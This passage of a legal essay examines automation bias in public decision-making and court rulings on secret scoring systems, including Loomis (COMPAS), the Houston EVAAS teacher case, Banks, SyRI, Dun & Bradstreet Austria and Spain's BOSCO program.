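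The second study also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. The teacher with the lowest predicted score had a traditionally Moroccan name for some participants and a Dutch name for others. Participants who saw the Moroccan name were significantly more likely to act on the score, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern, possibly also because of the scandal.

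An agency would overstate these results by citing them to show that its staff do not defer to machines. The experiments compared deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, and officials might defer too much to both. *Lavender* shows that this would be no defence, since the minister there deferred to another person. The selective adherence finding also matters for override rates, because if officials question low scores for some groups and accept them for others, the overrides themselves can discriminate.

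A study of real decisions gives the agency's case better support. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault sometimes made the software display the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and evidently used it. An official with only a flag and 90 seconds might not do as well, and the paper cites earlier research linking time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance.

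*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people at the US Military Academy less susceptible to automation bias than the general public, and suggests that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the bias. It adds that reducing automation bias does not necessarily cure algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The study's setting was military, so it is at best indirect evidence about a benefits office.

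Evidence about advice from language models is thinner. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that the models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible, but it tested the models rather than officials reading their output. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) looked at child-welfare work and found that the models could not reproduce the way caseworkers reach decisions through discussion and repeated reassessment. The practitioners who co-wrote it still saw value in using the models to pick out important signals from case documents. The paper warns that restrictive contracts can stop staff from finding out about a model, and that staff may come to over-rely on it. Neither study measured how often officials accept bad advice. When a model drafts a decision, a court can use the draft as evidence by comparing it with the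 version the official signed. An unchanged draft is suspicious, but a careful official may also sign a good draft without changing it.

### Automation bias in court

Tatiana Kazim and Joe Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that the existing grounds of review can deal with over-reliance on software, although English courts had not yet used them for that purpose. They cite fettering of discretion, considering irrelevant factors, and failing to weigh relevant ones, as an official may do by looking only at the score. They also cite the duty of inquiry, which requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to find out the relevant facts. An official who treats a flag as a substitute for investigation may breach it.

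The argument is most convincing where the claimant does not have to prove automation bias. If an official had to consider a doctor's letter in a tenant's file and didn't, the decision is unlawful whether or not a risk score caused the omission. Kazim and Tomlinson accept that other claims are harder. They give the example of a system that sorts cases by risk, where everyone marked high risk then receives an adverse decision. The court would have to determine whether officials had relied too heavily on the risk rating or whether the high-risk cases warranted those decisions.

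Judges cannot see into an official's mind, and American courts generally do not let claimants question officials about how they reached a decision. In a long dispute over livestock-market charges, the US Supreme Court held in 1936 that the official who decides must consider the evidence. In 1941 it held that the claimants should not have been allowed to question the agriculture secretary about how he had done so. Later cases allow such questioning if there is strong evidence of bad faith or no record of the reasons. In England, the claimant will usually face a written statement that the official considered the file, and will have little chance to cross-examine.

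The objection has less force when courts look at evidence of conduct, such as access logs, override rates and test files, which show what officials do. The CJEU took roughly this approach in SCHUFA. An official's sincerity does not settle the matter either. Research that Kazim and Tomlinson review suggests that people under a heavy workload may over-rely on a system even when they do not trust it. An official could therefore truthfully tell the court that they never trusted the system and still have followed it in almost every case.

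Getting the figures is the harder problem. As Kazim and Tomlinson point out, the government has to collect data detailed enough to analyse how officials respond to prompts, and claimants need access to it. Since a claimant who cannot prove the pattern normally loses, an agency may be better off keeping no log of overrides. Under Sales's formulation, the official is expected to show meaningful oversight, which would remove that advantage. The GDPR similarly requires whoever controls the data to be able to demonstrate that they are using it lawfully.

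## Two rulings on secret scoring systems: Loomis and Houston

A vendor's trade secret can deprive a claimant of evidence about the software, just as a missing override log can deprive them of evidence about the officials. In 2016 and 2017, two American courts considered whether due process allows a public body to use a score when the person affected cannot find out how the software produced it. Eric Loomis lost his challenge to a prison sentence in Wisconsin. Schoolteachers in Houston, who risked dismissal, won the right to a trial on the question, and their school district then settled.

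### The sentence

In February 2013 someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed that Loomis was driving and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. Loomis maintained that he had driven the car only later that evening. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

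A corrections officer's report for the judge included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. The software uses information from a person's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

These scores rank people against a comparison group. Freeman (2016) explains in *Algorithmic Injustice* that a score of 1 puts someone in the lowest tenth of the group, and Northpointe treats 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe built the comparison groups from more than 30,000 assessments carried out in 2004 and 2005. A person who scores 8 ranks above about 70% of the group, but the score alone does not give their chance of reoffending. If few people in the group reoffended, even someone with a high score could be unlikely to reoffend.

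The officer's report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment tools suggested he was extremely likely to reoffend. Horne sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. The maximum for the two charges was seventeen and a half years.

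Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and called David Thompson, a forensic psychologist. Thompson testified that Northpointe had not designed COMPAS for decisions about prison, and that a judge could not tell whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015), the written argument by Loomis's lawyer, repeats Thompson's analogy that even if 95% of defendants who go to trial are found guilty, a court cannot skip the next trial on the ground that the defendant is 95% likely to be guilty. The state called no witnesses. Horne refused a new hearing in January 2015, about seventeen months after the sentencing, and said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the scores.

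### Three due process arguments

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence on appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for six of the seven justices, and the seventh agreed with the result.

The court in *Loomis* was reviewing a judge's sentence, not an agency's decision. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, so the court never considered whether COMPAS was reliable enough to use at a trial. Loomis did not object to the corrections department using COMPAS for its own decisions about treatment and supervision. The case is therefore only indirect authority on what a benefits office or a school district may do with a secret score.

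Loomis mainly argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check a score whose formula was a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had based a death sentence partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. Bradley replied that Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including that police had arrested him 12 times before. He could have corrected any mistakes in the answers or pointed to other facts that made the scores look wrong.

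Bradley's answer deals with the inputs but not the calculation. If the software had mishandled a correct answer, Loomis would have had no way of finding out. He may not have seen all the inputs either. Freeman puts the full questionnaire at 137 questions, although some of them are used for a separate assessment of a person's needs. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed when Loomis later asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, described the 21 answers as the basis for his general reoffending score. But the government's lawyers had not seen the assessment, because state law kept it sealed.

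Loomis also argued that a sentence has to fit the individual, whereas COMPAS describes groups. Bradley agreed that it describes groups. The corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a poor record under supervision would get a medium or high violence score without ever having committed a violent offence. Bradley thought a sentence that depended on the score might breach due process, but that a judge who weighed it with other evidence could still fit the sentence to the person, and that the extra information might help. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the scores in about 10% of cases, and Bradley expected judges to use their discretion too.

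The last argument concerned gender, which Wisconsin judges may not use as a basis for a sentence. Because COMPAS's method was a trade secret, the parties could not agree on how it used gender. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor. The state said it assessed everyone the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. Freeman's account of separate male and female comparison groups fits the state's version, but Bradley did not need to decide which version was right. She held that using gender made the scores more accurate for both sexes, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, against which statistical accuracy may be a weaker defence.

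Requiring a defendant to prove how a secret formula affected his sentence seems harsh. According to Rosenberg's brief, the Court of Appeals had struggled to understand why Loomis was supposed to explain the gender scales when the vendor would not reveal how they worked.

### Limits and written cautions

Bradley restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider the scores when judging whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, but the scores may not be the deciding factor. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

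The permitted and prohibited uses of the scores are hard to separate in practice. A judge who concludes that someone cannot live safely in the community will usually send them to prison, so a score that is allowed to influence the first decision will often influence the second. Horne had cited the scores when he ruled out probation.

The court also required every pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores to set out these limits and give judges five cautions:

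- Northpointe has used its trade secret to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change.
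- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Horne had seen none of these cautions when he sentenced Loomis, although the officer's report had told him what the scores should not be used for. Bradley held that the omission did not matter because Horne had essentially given the scores "little or no weight". She relied on the sentencing transcript, where he discussed the other factors at length, and on his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

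This is the least convincing part of the ruling. Horne made the statement while deciding whether to undo his own sentence, and he could have been sincere but mistaken about what had influenced him. According to Rosenberg's brief, the Court of Appeals had said that Horne had relied on COMPAS and that the state had stopped arguing otherwise. But Loomis's lawyer conceded at the hearing that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS.

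Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately because she thought the majority used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. She wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS by weighing it with other evidence, but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process. The distinction makes sense in principle but is much harder to apply to a transcript in which a judge mentions a score in the same sentence as two other reasons.

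Justice Abrahamson joined the majority but admitted that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, and the court had refused it without explanation, over her dissent. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The refusal is hard to defend, especially since the majority cited Northpointe's user guide. The justices could have taken the company's obvious financial interest into account when reading the brief. Abrahamson would also have required sentencing judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

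Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The Department of Justice acknowledged that risk assessments raise new constitutional questions but advised the Court not to hear this appeal. The Court declined to hear it on 26 June 2017, without ruling on whether the Wisconsin Supreme Court had got the law right.

### Whether a warning helps a judge

The *Harvard Law Review*'s unsigned comment on the ruling, also titled *State v. Loomis*, argues that the cautions are unlikely to work. The cautions call for scepticism without indicating how much. Suppose a judge sees a score of 8 and reads that some studies have raised questions about minority offenders. Because the caution does not name the studies or give the size of the effect, the judge cannot tell whether to treat the 8 as a 7 or a 4, or whether the questions are relevant to the defendant. A judge could also overcorrect and disregard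 a low score that should have kept someone out of prison.

One reply is that the court may only have wanted judges to give the score less weight and look harder at the rest of the file, not to adjust the number. But judges still need some idea of how much less weight to give it, and the comment points out that they also face pressure to give it more. Legislatures and professional bodies recommend these tools, and people tend to give numbers that look expert more weight than other evidence. People also tend to anchor, which means staying too close to the first figure they see.

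Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the Wisconsin cautions experimentally in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (2021). According to Max Planck Law's summary, 878 Americans with jury experience considered 50 real cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The cautions changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying who went on to reoffend. Rewriting the cautions in plain language or adding that the predictions had low accuracy made essentially no difference.

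Participants followed the machine less often only when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and rewards for correct answers. Even then the effect was counterproductive, because participants departed from the advice more when it was closer to the truth. They were lay people deciding on bail, so a trained judge passing sentence might behave differently. But the result supports the *Harvard Law Review* comment's main point. The court had cited no evidence that its cautions would work.

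A judge could make better use of local results. If the corrections department reported what share of people in Wisconsin with each score reoffended, and how that share varied between groups, a judge would know roughly what an 8 meant without Northpointe having to reveal its formula. The comment suggests stricter measures, such as excluding secret tools or limiting their use until more studies exist. Collecting local results would be a reasonable condition for lifting such a limit.

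The requirement to give independent reasons is also weaker than it seems, because a judge sentencing someone with 12 previous arrests can always find other reasons for a severe sentence. If those reasons are enough by themselves, the score adds nothing. Otherwise, the score has affected the sentence even though the defendant could not fully contest the score.

The best argument for the court's decision is that judges were already predicting who would reoffend, often by intuition, which nobody can inspect either. Loomis also produced no evidence that his own scores were wrong. These points make the outcome reasonable on its facts, but they don't explain why a page of cautions was the right remedy for a score that nobody in court understood.

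### How Houston scored its teachers

Houston's school district started using value-added scores in 2011 to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. It licensed the EVAAS software from the company SAS. The 2017 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* outlines how EVAAS worked. The software compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. The district called this figure the Teacher Gain Index and used it to give each teacher one of five ratings.

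| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| -1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| -2 to just under -1 | Below |
| Less than -2 | Well below |

Dividing by the standard error makes sense because it stops a teacher from getting an extreme rating based on a very uncertain estimate, but the boundaries between ratings are still a problem. If two teachers each have a standard error of 2.0, one with a score of -4.02 gets -4.02 ÷ 2.0 = -2.01 and is rated "well below", while one with a score of -3.98 gets -1.99 and is rated "below". Their scores differ by 0.04, or one-fiftieth of the standard error, which is far too little to show that one teacher is better than the other.

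The standard error can also change a rating by itself. A score of -4.0 becomes -2.5 when divided by a standard error of 1.6, but -1.6 when divided by 2.5. Teachers with fewer tested pupils usually have larger standard errors, so two teachers with the same score can be placed in different bands because of class size.

The Houston school board's monitoring system used -2.00 as the cutoff for an ineffective teacher. The board wanted to keep no more than 15% of such teachers, and it judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. In 2012 it also made poor value-added results a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. Student performance, the part of the appraisal that used EVAAS, counted for half of a teacher's overall rating until 2014 and 30% the following year. The teachers alleged that supervisors had to align their classroom ratings with the EVAAS scores, but the district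 denied this.

### Why nobody could check a score

SAS treated its source code and methods as trade secrets and would not show them to the teachers or the district. The district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so. It conceded that a teacher who tried to reproduce a score would fail. The teachers' expert, Rothstein, also failed, although he had far more access to the code than any individual teacher. If SAS had made a mistake, nobody else was in a position to find it, though Rothstein's failure does not prove that any score was wrong.

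Correcting a known mistake was also difficult. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's result without paying to rerun the whole analysis, and that this could change every other teacher's report, because each score is a comparison. In a much simplified example, the pupils of three teachers gain 2, 4 and 6 points, so the average is 4 and the weakest teacher is 2 points below it. If the third figure is corrected to 9, the average rises to 5. The weakest teacher is now 3 points below average and the middle one is 1 point below, although their own pupils' results are the same. With thousands of teachers, one correction would normally move the other scores very little, but a hundredth of a point could be enough to move someone near a boundary across it.

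Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith called this the "house-of-cards fragility" of the system. A teacher could not be sure of her own score without access to the data behind everyone else's. The district told her which pupils were linked to her and how much of their teaching it had credited to her, so she could catch some mistakes in those records, but she could not check the other data or the calculation.

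### The drug tests in Banks

Most of the teachers had a constitutionally protected interest in keeping their jobs, at least until their current contracts ended. The district therefore had to explain the reasons for dismissal in enough detail for them to show any error. Smith relied on a case about urine samples to decide the question of secret scores.

In 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dismissed two air traffic controllers in Fort Worth, James Banks and Harold Faulkner, after a private laboratory found traces of cocaine in their samples. Both men denied using drugs. Their lawyer asked for the samples so that another laboratory could test them, but the FAA had let the first laboratory throw them away. In *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, held that due process entitled the controllers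 to a chance to run their own test.

The FAA argued that the controllers could have questioned the laboratory's director about its methods. The court considered this a poor substitute because the director would defend the results and the laboratory might have mixed up the samples. The FAA also argued that it had never possessed the samples. The court answered that an agency that intended to rely on a private laboratory's test had a duty to make sure the samples survived. With the test results excluded, no credible evidence remained, and the court reversed the dismissals. It left the agency to decide whether to hold new hearings and allowed it to keep testing the two men for a time.

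Smith had to follow the Fifth Circuit, and he thought the teachers' case was in one respect even stronger than the controllers'. Drug testing is a routine way to detect a physical substance, while EVAAS used a recent and disputed method to measure effectiveness, an intangible quality. The district had given teachers general explanations of EVAAS, but the Fifth Circuit had found the FAA's general explanation of the laboratory's methods insufficient.

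The comparison with *Banks* is imperfect. The FAA had let evidence disappear, whereas SAS still had its code, and a court could have considered ordering it to show the code to an expert in confidence. The evidence in *Banks* was also the only evidence against the controllers, while the district called the EVAAS score just one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider. Smith replied that, given the board's policies, "it beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score.

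The figures support the district slightly more than Smith acknowledged. The district removed 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of its "ineffective" teachers in the three school years to 2014, so at least three-quarters stayed each year. But some letters recommending dismissal expressly cited value-added scores, and the teachers only had to show a realistic threat to their jobs.

### The ruling and the settlement

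The district had argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but added that the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. He wrote that if a public body bases important employment decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy" and leave the trade secrets alone. The agency can then either find a system that people can check or use none.

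The district had asked for summary judgment, which means winning without a trial because the other side has no case worth trying. Smith viewed the evidence in the light most favourable to the teachers and refused the request on their procedural due process claim, but he dismissed their other claims, including one that the scores were irrational. His ruling was not a final judgment and did not overturn anything. He was a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge, who could decide the case because both sides had consented. No appeal court reviewed his ruling.

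For this claim, he treated a score as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method and from the right data. Whether the method measured good teaching was a separate question, so a district could satisfy this part of the ruling with a transparent system that measured teaching poorly.

The district had stopped using EVAAS in 2016, but Smith treated the dispute as unresolved because the district was still considering value-added systems, including EVAAS. Andy Dewey, a retired history teacher and one of the plaintiffs, told Courthouse News that any settlement talks would cover a possible return to EVAAS.

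The two sides settled that October. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reported that the district would stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores to dismiss teachers and would pay $237,000 in legal fees. *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, specifies that the district may not use a score to dismiss a teacher while the teacher cannot independently test or challenge it. The district also agreed to set up a panel that includes teachers to make recommendations about appraisals.

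Zeph Capo, the local union's president, said this in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. Under the terms AFT describes, though, the district could resume these dismissals if it found a vendor that disclosed its calculations.

### How far the two rulings conflict

| | Loomis | Houston |
|---|---|---|
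| Interest at stake | Liberty | A protected job |
| Who used the score | A sentencing judge | A school district |
| Weight of the score | Little or none, by the judge's own account | Up to half of the appraisal, and a ground for ending a contract |
| Inputs the person could check | 21 answers about his past | A list of her pupils and her share of their teaching |
| Could the person check the calculation? | No | No |
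| Remedy sought | A new sentencing hearing | An order against future use in dismissals |

Loomis faced prison and the Houston teachers faced dismissal, yet he got less protection than they did, largely because his score carried less weight in the decision. Bradley accepted that a score which determined the outcome would raise due process problems, so she might well have ruled for the teachers on their evidence. Smith would have found it hard to apply *Banks* to Loomis, whose criminal record would have supported the sentence without COMPAS. In a footnote, Smith described *Loomis* as a case about a "non-determinative factor", which suggests that he saw no conflict between the rulings.

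The courts differed more in how they determined the weight given to the score. Bradley largely accepted the decision-maker's account. Smith looked at the board's targets, its written grounds for ending contracts and the dismissal letters, and did not believe the district's claim that the score was one factor among several. His method is better suited to reviewing agencies.

Bradley and Smith also disagreed about how much a person needs to be able to check. Bradley thought that, for a score with limited influence, it was enough that Loomis could correct the inputs and argue against the result. Smith wanted the teachers to be able to test the calculation too, because software can produce a wrong answer from correct data. COMPAS has a milder version of the problem Smith found in EVAAS, since each score depends on a comparison group whose data the defendant cannot see. But correcting one defendant's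 file would not normally change another's score, because Northpointe had set the comparison group in advance.

The remedy the teachers sought made their case easier to win. Loomis wanted to reopen his sentence, so the court could ask whether the score had affected it. The teachers wanted to stop the district from using the scores in future, so they did not have to prove that a particular score was wrong or that a teacher would otherwise have kept her job. Their union, which had 6,100 members, also gathered policies and dismissal letters that one teacher would have struggled to obtain.

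### What later courts have done

*Loomis* has mainly helped the prosecution. In *People v. Younglove* (2019), the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a similar due process challenge to COMPAS scores in a pre-sentence report. In *State v. Gordon* and *State v. Guise* (2018), defendants objected to a different risk tool, but the Iowa Supreme Court declined to decide the constitutional question because they had not raised it before the sentencing judge. It did the same a year later in *State v. Headley*. Defendants who first ask how a score works on appeal may therefore be too late to get a ruling on the constitutional question.

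In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas judge used a risk assessment to set the conditions of a defendant's probation but refused to let him see more than a summary. The Kansas Court of Appeals held that this denied him due process because he could not challenge the information in the assessment. The result fits with *Loomis* because Walls, unlike Loomis, could not check the answers that had gone into his assessment. Together the two cases suggest that a defendant has a good claim to see the inputs but a much weaker one to see the formula.

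The US Supreme Court does not appear to have returned to the question of how much of a secret calculation a person may see. The 2026 ruling on the humanities grants did not settle it, because ChatGPT's explanations were already in the government's spreadsheets.

*Houston* has less formal authority than *Loomis*, because a trial judge's interim ruling does not bind other courts and the settlement prevented an appeal. Disputes like the one in *Houston* may also have become less common. Congress had already reduced the emphasis on test scores in federal education law, so districts had less reason to dismiss teachers over them.

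*Banks* binds federal trial judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but later practice has narrowed its effect on drug testing. Laboratories now commonly split a sample so that a second laboratory can test the other half, and a federal appeals court has reasoned that an employee who had used this procedure had received whatever *Banks* required. An agency with a secret scoring system could try something similar by letting an independent expert see the code in confidence and recalculate the disputed score. For EVAAS, the expert would also have needed the data for every teacher in the comparison.

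## How courts obtain the workings of a secret system

The judge in Houston kept the vendor's trade secrets protected and questioned the policy that relied on them. This approach works if claimants want an agency to stop using a system. But a court deciding whether one person's score was wrong usually needs to know something about how the software produced it, and the court can learn this without making the whole system public.

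### What a court can order

The main options, roughly from the least intrusive to the most, are these:

| Order | What a challenger can check | What it costs | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain description | Whether the system has a lawful purpose and uses permitted factors | Some of an official's time | Whether the software matches the description |
| Design and test documents | What the agency asked for, and which faults it knew about | Searching and redacting files | Faults that nobody tested for |
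| The claimant's input data | Wrong or outdated facts | Little, if the agency kept them | How the software used the facts |
| Expert access in confidence | Whether the calculation is right | Expert fees and court supervision | The details, from the public and perhaps the claimant |
| Source code for the claimant's side | Every rule the programmers wrote | A skilled reader, and some risk of leaks | Anything the system learned from data |
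| Public release | Errors that no claimant has noticed | The greatest risk of copying, attack and evasion | Whatever the agency leaves out of the release |

A more intrusive disclosure order does not always help a claimant more. Suppose a council gives housing applicants 10 points for each child, and its software gives a mother of three only 20 points. If a clerk entered two children instead of three, a printout of her input data would reveal the mistake, but the source code would not. If the software wrongly leaves out children over 16, her data and a description of the points scheme will both look correct. The test documents would reveal the fault only if somebody had tried the software on a family with a 17-year-old. An expert who could run her file through the software would probably find it quickly.

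It seems sensible for a court to start with the input data and the design and test documents in almost every case, and to order access to the software if they leave a specific question unanswered.

### The duty of candour

English courts rarely order disclosure, because they rely on the public body's duty of candour. The body gives its account in a witness statement, and may have to pay costs if it is not candid. Sales quotes Lord Bingham's explanation in a 2006 case, *Tweed*, that disclosure can be "costly, time-consuming, oppressive and unnecessary". Judges have generally refused to let claimants test the public body's evidence unless some material suggests that it may be inaccurate. A claimant challenging a secret system is unlikely to have such material.

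A claimant must show an arguable case to get the court's permission to proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty of candour applies before a claim begins. Sales suggests that it should in challenges to automated decisions, because claimants need to know how the system operates to show an arguable case.

He made the suggestion in a lecture, so it does not bind anyone. Government lawyers could object that departments would have to answer many letters from people who never sue. But a department could prepare most of the answer once for each system and add only each person's own data. Early disclosure might also prevent some claims, since a person who learns that the software had the right facts and applied a published rule may decide not to sue.

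Sales expects that courts might have to use confidentiality rings for commercially sensitive code. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets gives an example, although it covers lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets, not judicial review. Under the directive, a judge can limit access to documents and hearings to a small number of people, who must include at least one person from each side and each side's lawyers. The judge can also publish the judgment without the secret passages. American judges use protective orders for much the same purpose.

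A confidentiality ring that admits only lawyers and experts has two drawbacks. First, an expert might see that the software treats a gap in someone's work record as a sign of fraud, but only the claimant knows she spent those months in hospital, and the expert may not be allowed to ask her about it. The court can reduce this problem by giving the claimant all her own data and keeping only the calculation inside the ring. Second, the next claimant may have to start again, because the experts in the first case cannot tell anyone outside the ring what they found.

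### Records that only the vendor holds

The duty of candour is little help when only the vendor knows how the software works, as in Houston. A court can first ask whether the agency's contract entitles the agency to documents or an audit. It may also be able to order the vendor to disclose information. American litigants can subpoena a company that is not a party to the case, and English civil procedure allows disclosure orders against non-parties, though they would be unusual in judicial review. In the EU, a data-protection authority can demand information from the agency and from a company that processes personal data on the agency's behalf.

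Vendors replace their software, so the version that scored the claimant may be gone by the hearing. A court may need to order the agency and the vendor to keep that version and its settings before deciding who can see them.

If the vendor still refuses, the court must decide which side bears the consequences. In *Banks*, the Fifth Circuit made the agency bear them after a private laboratory had thrown away the samples. Sales similarly proposes that, where there are signs of a systemic problem, the court could require the authority to explain how the system operates and what results it produces, beyond the claimant's own case. He adds that courts can already draw conclusions against a party that fails to call a witness who could explain the facts.

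Sales justifies this by saying that the agency will have the information, which is not true if only the vendor has it. Even then, the burden seems to belong with the agency, because it chose the vendor and could have insisted on access before signing the contract, while the claimant had no say in either decision.

### SyRI

A court may be able to decide a case without the missing information by treating its absence as a legal fault. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The law let public bodies link data from 17 broad categories, including work, tax, housing and property. The software compared the linked files with a risk model, and government analysts checked the matches. If a case still looked suspicious, the minister issued a "risk report" marking the person as worth investigating, and nobody had to tell the person.

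Several privacy and civil rights groups sued. The state replied that SyRI was a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies between existing records. Rarer risk indicators carried more points, and a total below a cut-off produced no match. But the state refused to disclose the model or its indicators, because people could then adjust their behaviour.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) records that the judges could not tell whether the state's description of SyRI was correct. They accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that linking files was a legitimate way to fight it, but held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to respect for private life because nobody could verify how the system selected people. The state had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts. Without seeing the indicators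 the model used, the court could not assess whether it was treating poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

The law had other defects besides secrecy. It covered so much data that the judges found it hard to think of any personal data it excluded, and no independent body reviewed a project before it started. It is unclear whether secrecy alone would have been enough.

The claimants won without seeing the model. They had asked the court to order disclosure of the models used in particular projects, but it refused. It pointed out that a separate administrative procedure was available, and held that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not by itself require the state to hand over the model. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal.

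The court also left the state a way to keep a future model secret. It objected to secrecy without "further legal safeguards to compensate", so giving an independent reviewer full access to the model might have been enough. Such a review would protect the public better than an official's assurance, but a person who received a risk report would still have to trust the reviewer.

Because SyRI's workings were secret, the judges relied on what ministers had told parliament and assumed that the system was not using deep learning, a form of machine learning. They did so even though they had just found that they could not check the state's account of what SyRI was. Courts sometimes have to accept the government's description of a system when they cannot get the facts themselves.

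### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading European ruling on what a person can demand to know about an automated decision came from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator refused the contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, found that she could not afford it. But the information the agency later sent her indicated that her credit was very good. The agency said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and that trade secrets prevented it from telling her more.

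An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. This information would have let CK recalculate her score, which the Houston teachers could not do with theirs.

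The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the General Data Protection Regulation required so much. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The agency cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

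Someone might learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then correct the recorded length of her tenancy or argue that it should not matter. But she could not tell whether the software had calculated her result correctly, or whether the explanation was true.

The ruling on trade secrets partly fills that gap. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that a country cannot make it a rule that trade secrets normally override the person's right to the information, as Austrian law did. A judge can therefore compare the explanation with the formula even if the claimant sees only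 the explanation. Most judges would need an expert for this, as the Vienna court did.

The regulation also covers public bodies, so someone a tax office scores could rely on the same right. But the right applies to solely automated decisions, and an agency may argue that an official made the final decision. National law can also restrict the right where necessary and proportionate. British courts do not have to follow the ruling but may take it into account.

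### BOSCO

In Spain, a non-profit group won a right to the source code of BOSCO, a government program that decides which applicants get a low-income discount on their electricity bills. The discount takes 35% or 50% off part of the bill, depending on how poor the household is. The electricity company enters an applicant's details into BOSCO, which checks official databases and returns a green or red flag without giving reasons. The company has to follow the result.

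Civio, which monitors public institutions, asked the ministry in 2018 for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The ministry then supplied one document describing what the program did and another showing how it would respond to different kinds of applicant.

Two courts refused to order the release of the code. The first court thought that the two documents already showed how the program worked and that it worked correctly. This reasoning is weak because a specification describes what a program is supposed to do, and the code may not match it. Civio claimed to have found such mismatches, saying that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and asked large families for consent that the rules did not require.

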